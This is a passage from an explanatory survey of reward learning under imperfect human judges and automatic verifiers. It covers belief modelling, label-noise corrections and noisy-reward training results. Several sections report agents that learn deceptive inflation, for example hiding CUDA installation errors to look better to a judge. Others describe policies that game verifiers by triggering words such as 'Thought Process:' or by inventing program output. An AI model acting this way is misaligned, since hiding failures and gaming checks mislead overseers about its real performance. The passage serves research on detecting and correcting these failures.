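With a 50% chance of success, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the judge. With a 10% chance, it should stop, but a suspicious judge would take the resulting short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent then looks best to her if it attempts an installation that is unlikely to succeed and logs the failure. Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever $1-6b>-4$, or $b<5/6$. In simulated training, the learned policy switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

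### Looking better, and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the policy that has the highest true return. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy has a higher apparent return, and the judge overestimates its return more. In overjustification, the learned policy has a lower true return, and the judge underestimates its return less. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

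They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if each history always produces the same observation, the learned policy maximizes apparent return but not true return, and the best policy does the opposite. The reason is simple. Let $J$ be a policy's true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent return, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the judge overestimates and underestimates it. Then

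$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

Compared with the best policy, the learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is called deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is called overjustification.

### Would it help to know what the judge believes?

Suppose the developer knows the judge's beliefs exactly. Let $B$ be the belief matrix, which has a row for each observation and a column for each history. Its entries are the probabilities that the judge assigns to the histories after seeing an observation. If the vector $G$ holds the true returns, the judge's expected returns are

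$$v=BG.$$

Unlimited comparisons determine $v$ up to a constant. But if some vector $k$ satisfies $Bk=0$, the returns $G+k$ lead to exactly the same choices as $G$. With stopping, hidden failure and visible failure as the columns, and $b=0.5$,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

The judge's choices show that the short log is worth −2 on average. Stopping and hidden failure could therefore have returns of 1 and −5, −2 and −2, or −5 and 1. A reward model that learns the last pair rewards the agent for hiding failures, even though it uses the correct belief matrix.

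A vector like $k$ exists unless $B$ has a left inverse, the same rank condition as for a transition matrix. A belief matrix can't have one if there are fewer observations than histories, which is always the case when different histories look alike.

Lang and colleagues find one way to avoid this problem. In their model, rewards belong to states, and different histories pass through the same states, so only some vectors $k$ are possible changes in returns, and only these leave the returns ambiguous. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install the package NumPy, and a silent success looks the same to the judge as stopping after Python. The states involved in stopping also occur in other histories, so comparisons of those histories determine the return from stopping. The return from the silent success then follows from the judge's average.

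In tests with a simulated judge on four cases, two for each example, ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy every time. A reward model that used the correct belief matrix led to the best policy in three cases. In the other case ($b$ = 50% in the table), the agent still hid its errors because the returns were ambiguous.

Small errors in the assumed beliefs matter less. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct matrix leaves no ambiguity and the error in the assumed matrix is small enough, the error in the returns is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, though. Suppose a judge suspects a hidden failure with probability 40% after one kind of log and 60% after another. The true gap between a clean run and a hidden failure is 6, so she values the first log 1.2 higher (0.2 × 6). A developer who assumes probabilities of 45% and 55% infers a gap of 1.2/0.1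 = 12. One who assumes 55% and 45% infers −12 and concludes that hidden failures are better than clean runs.

### Beliefs about features

Few judges assign probabilities to every possible history. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. The true return is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the judge's rating is a sum with the same weights over the features she believes are present.

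Suppose validity adds 2 to a program's value and a security hole subtracts 10. The judge misses the hole in a valid program and rates it 2. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings are consistent with a hole having any effect on value, even adding 10. But if she notices one in another valid program and rates that program −8, we can work out that a hole subtracts 10. We can then correct the first program's value to −8, provided we know that it has a hole and that she missed it.

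Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine all returns if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the judge sometimes believes she sees. The weights may be negative. She can misread many cases as long as we know how she misreads them, but she must recognise each kind of flaw at least some of the time. In our medical question, a reviewer can overlook a dangerous drug interaction in answer A as long as she notices the same kind of interaction elsewhere. If no reviewer has ever heard of that kind of interaction, their ratings contain no information about how bad it is.

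Since nobody knows a judge's exact beliefs, Lang and Forré also allow a broader model that can represent every pair of true returns and ratings that the correct model can. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that fits the ratings gives the correct returns. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, and often more.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a capable language model, using its internal representation of an AI system's behaviour as the features. To imitate the judge's beliefs, a developer could prompt the language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The developer would fit a linear reward to human ratings using the imitated beliefs, then apply it to the capable model's own representation of the behaviour. Lang and Forré did not test this, and they say it is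 unclear whether prompting a model to imitate people in writing also changes its internal representations. An earlier version would also have to miss the same things that people miss.

### Estimating how judges err

The usual way to estimate a transition matrix in weakly supervised learning starts from anchor points, items whose true label is certain. If C is certainly right in some group of cases, $q=Tp$ reduces to the column of $T$ for C, so the shares of those cases in which a nurse says A, B and C are her error rates when C is right. Estimating the other columns requires anchor points for A and B.

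If nobody has marked the anchor points, we can look for them among the answers that judges approve most and least often. Suppose judges approve 80% of answers of the most-approved kind and 30% of the least-approved kind. If the first kind contains only right answers and the second only wrong ones, judges approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. But if 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second are right, judges approve about 87% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. In that case, using the 80% and 30% figures underestimates the judges' accuracy, and the correction treats the most-approved kind as 100% right when only 90% of it is.

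Yao and colleagues point out that estimating flip rates is mathematically the same problem as estimating the share of good answers among unlabeled ones, so it also requires irreducibility or an anchor set. The error can be much larger on hard questions than in the example. If judges approve a persuasive wrong answer 95% of the time, more often than any right one, the method uses it as an anchor point and so treats it as certainly right.

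A small set of true labels avoids this guesswork. If judges approve 80 of 100 answers known to be right, a developer can estimate their approval rate for right answers at 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. All these methods require some cases where the right answer is known for certain from something other than the judges' agreement. For example, a later test may have settled a diagnosis, or the developer may give lay judges questions that specialists can answer. The results apply to questions nobody can answer only if people make the same kinds of errors on those questions as on the known cases.

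### When the error rate depends on the item

Suppose people intend to prefer one answer with probability $p$, but a share $e$ of the comparisons of this pair state the reverse order, and the developer assumes a share $\hat e$. The observed preference is $\tilde p=e+(1-2e)p$. The developer's corrected estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\tilde p-\hat e}{1-2\hat e},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p-p=\frac{(e-\hat e)(1-2p)}{1-2\hat e}.$$

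Equivalently, the correction multiplies the distance between $p$ and one half by $(1-2e)/(1-2\hat e)$. If the assumed rate $\hat e$ and the true rate $e$ are both below one half, the order is right but the reward difference is too large or too small. If a pair's true rate is above one half, its order is reversed.

Correcting for the average error rate can still distort rewards when the error rate varies between pairs. Suppose that, without errors, people would prefer the better answer 80% of the time in each of two pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. Labels are flipped 5% of the time on the easy pair and 35% on the hard one, and the developer corrects both using the average, 20%. The corrected preferences are 95% and 65%, which give reward differences of 2.94 and 0.62, so the same difference in quality counts almost five times as much on the easy pair.

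As with propensities that vary between answers, the data can't reveal the separate rates.

### Judges who trust the AI system

*Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, bears on whether people's errors vary systematically. Its 192 participants each got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then consulted an older OpenAI language model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

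People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after consulting the model, below the model's 75%. Consulting it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. On the 192 questions where the model was wrong, people gave the right answer only 72 times, and in 20 of those 72 cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation.

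From these figures we can calculate how a correction would perform if a developer used people's verdicts to measure the model's accuracy. People were wrong 29% of the time overall, so the developer might assume that 29% of verdicts are flipped at random. (The table counts everyone who didn't favour the right answer as favouring the wrong one.)

| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
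| People side with the model | 82% | 62.5% | 77% |
| Estimated accuracy after correcting for 29% flips | 126% | 80% | 114% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The uncorrected 77% happens to be close to the truth because people reject many right answers and accept about as many wrong ones. The correction makes the estimate much less accurate because it assumes people are equally likely to err whether the model is right or wrong.

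A transition matrix with separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers recovers the true accuracy. If people accept a share $a$ of the model's answers, the estimate is $(a-0.625)/(0.82-0.625)$, which is 75% here. A developer could measure both rates on questions with known answers. But the two rates are close together, so a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. Suppose another model is also 75% accurate, but people accept 72.5% of its wrong answers instead of 62.5%. The old matrix would then give an estimate of 88%.

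The error rates also depend on how people work. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people searched online to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A developer would therefore have to remeasure the error rates after changing the instructions or tools that judges use.

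### Keeping every reward that fits

A developer who can't determine the reward can keep all the rewards that fit the feedback and choose an action that works tolerably under each of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. "C is better than A", for instance, excludes every reward that scores A higher. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set $\mathcal R$. If $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$, they choose

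$$x^*=\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x).$$

The largest loss that $x^*$ can have for any reward in the set is the most a developer can lose by not knowing the reward, and the developer can calculate it before acting.

In their simulation, a learner uses six pieces of feedback to estimate how much better one driving policy is than another. The true difference is 0.39, but the feasible rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If the learner picked an arbitrary reward from the set, as most methods do, the error could be twice that, 1.64. Even with the robust estimate, the learner doesn't know which policy is better, because the range includes both negative and positive differences. Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm for estimates of this type, though not for every use of a reward.

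A robust choice can be an incautious one. Suppose the earlier agent, which has a 50% chance of installing CUDA, must try. A success is worth the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, and a visible failure is worth −4. The judge's comparisons determine only the average value of stopping and a hidden failure, which is −2. If all returns lie between −11 and 11, a hidden failure is worth between −11 and 7. Hiding errors rather than logging them could therefore lower the expected return by up to 3.5 or raise it by up to 5.5. Hiding errors has the smaller worst-case loss, so it is the robust choice. Logging becomes the robust choice if the developer adds the constraint that a hidden failure is never better than a visible one, but that constraint can't be inferred from the comparisons.

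The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, and systematic errors can exclude it. Suppose the right answer's reward is 1 higher than a persuasive wrong answer's, and the feedback so far allows any difference from −2 to 2. The robust estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 2 and an actual error of 1. If the judges then agree that the wrong answer is better, only differences from −2 to 0 remain. The estimate becomes −1, and the calculated worst-case error falls to 1 even though the actual error rises to 2.

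## Does a consistent reward model stay reliable when a policy is trained on it?

Even if a developer knows exactly how judges err and corrects for it, consistency guarantees only a small average error on outputs like those in the training data. A policy trained on the reward model moves towards the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so training can push the policy towards the reward model's errors.

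### How far can an average error grow?

For one prompt, let $\mu$ be the distribution of outputs in the data, $\pi$ the policy, and $e(y)$ the learned reward of output $y$ minus its true reward. The density ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is how many times more often the policy gives $y$ than the data contain it. Weighting by this ratio turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's outputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

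$$\mathbb E_\pi|e|=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\Big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]}.$$

The first root depends on how far the policy has moved from the data. The second root is the root-mean-square error on the data, which a consistent method drives to zero.

We can calculate the first root exactly for best-of-$n$ selection, where a system draws $n$ outputs from $\mu$ and returns the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be an output's percentile by score, as a number between 0 and 1. All $n$ outputs fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the density ratio at percentile $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, and its mean square is

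$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

For $n=100$ this is about 50, and its square root is 7.1. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data may therefore become an average error of 0.71 on the selected outputs.

Errors of almost this size can occur. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of outputs by 1 and scores the rest perfectly, so its root-mean-square error is 0.1. If the overrated outputs are also the highest-scoring 1%, best-of-100 selection returns one of them 63% of the time. The average error is 0.01 on the data and 0.63 on the selected outputs.

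More data still help, but the policy increases the number of examples needed. If the root-mean-square error shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt N$ rate for $N$ examples, offsetting the factor of 7.1 takes 50 times as many examples. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the factor is $e^{D}$ if the scores follow a normal distribution, where $D$ is the policy's KL divergence from $\mu$. The factor is 7.4 at $D = 2$ and 148 at $D = 5$. If the policy produces outputs that never occur in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, as with the coverage condition for outcome scores.

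The factors also multiply when a system selects at every step. Choosing the best of four continuations at each of ten steps raises the bound on the error by a factor of 62. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) observe that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step-by-step verifier can cause standard search methods to fail catastrophically.

### Random errors in an automatic verifier

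Researchers can measure how often such failures occur only if they know both the reward a policy received and the reward it deserved. The best-tested case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. The verifier may be a program that compares answers with a key, a set of unit tests that run code, or another language model.

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It accepts wrong answers at a false positive rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a false negative rate $\rho^-$. Right answers then earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$. The difference is

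$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The determinant of the verifier's transition matrix is $J$, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. It plays the same role as $1-2e$ did for flipped comparisons. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, $J=0.7$, so a right answer earns on average 0.7 more reward than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. With 60% false positives and 50% false negatives, $J=-0.1$, so wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

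Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to a policy trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. If the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability $p$, then in their simplest model $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Mistakes die out if $J$ is positive and take over if $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of learning (its "rate") but not the final result (its "fate").

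They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8 |
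| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of learning changed near $J=0$, as predicted. The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result on the last stage of training, but that result predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. Their equation does explain the difference earlier in training. On a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The order reverses once the policy solves a prompt more than half the time. This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful in small models trained on school mathematics.

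That study also tested whether extra computation makes up for errors, but generating more answers per prompt did not close the gap to clean training. A KL penalty is one reason why errors can lower the final accuracy. Errors weaken the reward's pull on the policy, while the penalty pulls the policy back as strongly as before. Suppose a policy starts at 20% accuracy and the penalty has weight $\beta=0.5$. The best policy is then 65% accurate with a perfect verifier and 50% accurate with a verifier that has $J=0.7$, however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO with a KL penalty also ends at a lower accuracy when the rewards contain errors.

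### Correcting the policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which training changes the policy, and the backward and forward corrections for weak labels both have a version for it. Backward correction replaces the verifier's reward $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

A verifier might accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. If accepted answers then get a reward of 1.14 and rejected ones get −0.29, right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

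Standard GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the average reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. Without the division, and with the same error rates for every prompt, the correction only multiplies each answer's advantage over the average by $1/J$, which makes the signal stronger without changing which answers it favours. Multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ and dividing the learning rate by $J$ would have the same effect.

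*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) also derives a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate $\rho^-$. For example, we can give accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$. Right answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones $-J$, so training moves the policy away from wrong answers. Because the forward correction doesn't divide by $J$, it remains stable when errors are frequent. During training, a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the main verifier rejected, to estimate the false negative rate.

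El Mansouri and colleagues tested backward correction with real reward models, converting their scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. One accepted 2% of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and rejected 39% of right ones. A policy with one billion parameters reached 52.5% accuracy without the correction and 59.2% with it. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points. In tests with random flips, the correction recovered only part of the loss when $J$ was close to zero. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, it raised the billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 35.0% to 38.5% and a smaller policy's from 48.4% to 56.3%. With a perfect verifier, the two policies reached 65.7% and 74.3%, respectively.

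The error rates were measured on a fifth of the training problems, which were set aside and all had known answers. The wrong solutions were made by altering right ones, for example by changing numbers. A policy's own mistakes may be more persuasive than these, in which case the measured false positive rate is too low.

### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers used to train a model in an earlier study and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. The model, trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers, had come within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The study was one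 of several that had suggested reinforcement learning hardly needs correct labels.

They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and had a second language model look for matches that the comparison had missed. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Training on these gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. These scores were no better than those from rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

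These findings are compatible with Rad and colleagues' findings because a wrong answer key differs from a random flip. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the key, so $J$ is negative for that problem even if its average over all problems is positive. The wrong labels were also mistakes that the same model had made before, so it could easily repeat them. The model's average reward was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the policy can produce a matching answer.

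Corrections that assume one error rate for all problems can't fix this. Zhu and Kang made half of the labels wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rate. Neither this correction nor four other improved algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below training on correct labels.

Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 database questions sampled at random from a public training set. Five models trained on the original labels were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

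### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier that can be fooled in the same way on every problem is more dangerous than a wrong answer key, which does damage on one problem at a time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. They call a false positive exploitable if it depends on a property of the answer that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce.

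The clearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to a perfect verifier. One faulty verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can begin a correct solution with "Certainly", but to include "python" it learned to write a program and make up the program's output, so training reinforced a method that gives wrong answers.

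Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends mainly on how often the triggering behaviour occurs before training and whether answers that show it are more or less accurate than average. The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. One verifier accepted answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

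False negatives did less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

Verifiers used in practice have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model that tended to approve answers that began with a typical opening for reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Other errors remain harmless because the policy finds no general way to trigger them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies unit tests that miss particular bugs in particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment with such tests, the training reward rose by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2.

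Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from the Qwen family. Models can react very differently to reward errors. When 30% of rewards were flipped, one Llama model collapsed during training, although $J=0.4$ should only have slowed its learning.

### Why the error rates change during training

Exploitable errors also undermine the corrections. The false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently gives, so it can change even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first. $J$ is then 0.99, so a correction based on it changes almost nothing. But an answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while other answers get 1 only if they are right, so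 the policy learns to use the word every time. The false positive rate then rises to 100% and $J$ falls to zero.

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted approximate answers had a false positive rate of nearly 100% after about 50 of 500 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the policy had little to learn from.

As a model improves, its wrong answers can also become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose the verifier also rejects 10% of right answers from either model, and the strong model is right 60% of the time. It then accepts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 83% = 87% of the strong model's answers. A developer who corrects for verifier errors using the weak model's rates would estimate that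 the strong model is right (0.87 − 0.32)/(0.90 − 0.32) = 95% of the time, instead of 60%.

That comparison didn't involve training, but something similar happened when a weak language model graded medical answers during training. Of the criteria it newly counted as met, the share that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend.

A developer could measure the error rates again on the policy's current outputs, but this requires true labels for those outputs. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Where training would otherwise have stalled, using it on one step in ten prevented most of the loss. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and in most cases the policy kept triggering the error.

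### Training on rejections only

When people can't confirm a right answer, they may still be able to refute some wrong ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose learning from these refutations alone. Before training, a small set of public tests for CodeContests programming problems rejected 91% of wrong programs and no right ones, but 21% of the programs that passed were wrong. On logic puzzles, where the verifier checked only some of the rules, 73% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The method treats accepted answers as unlabeled, so the problem is the reverse of learning from approvals alone.

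For each rejected answer $y$, the method adds the loss

$$\frac2\beta\ln\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is now a setting of this loss, not the strength of a KL penalty. The loss pushes the probability of $y$ down, and the push weakens as the probability falls below its starting value. With $\beta=1$, it is 18% as strong once the probability has fallen to a tenth. The method also multiplies the loss by the share of answers to the same prompt that the verifier accepted. If it accepted 4 of 16 answers, each rejection counts a quarter, and if it accepted none, the prompt has no effect.

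The second safeguard is needed because a rejection doesn't show where the lost probability should go. Suppose the policy answers our medical question with A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, and reviewers can refute only A. If training removes A and the other answers keep their proportions, B rises to 60% and C to 30%. The wrong answer B gains twice as much as the right answer C because it was more common. With four options, enough further rejections would leave only C. But an open-ended question has countless wrong answers, and a policy that moves away from one may move to another that is just as bad. If some of the policy's answers to a prompt have passed the check, the probability has at least some acceptable answers to move to.

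Xu and colleagues trained models with four and eight billion parameters on programming, logic and mathematics without true labels. They mainly measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. Averaged over five benchmarks, this was 52.9% for the smaller model with their method, 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% without training. Their method did best on nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was on a set of mathematics problems where the larger model, used as its own verifier, had flagged only about 9% of its wrong answers before training.

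The results look different for a single attempt. These are the smaller model's results on CodeContests:

| Problems solved (%) | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Rejections only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Training on rejections kept the model's answers varied, so a large set of attempts was more likely to include a correct one. But it hardly raised single-answer accuracy, which fell slightly on a second programming benchmark, from 26.0% to 25.3%. GRPO improved single-answer accuracy much more, even though some of the programs it rewarded were wrong. Someone has to recognise the correct answer among 512 attempts to benefit from them, and a verifier that can only refute answers may fail to reject several wrong ones.
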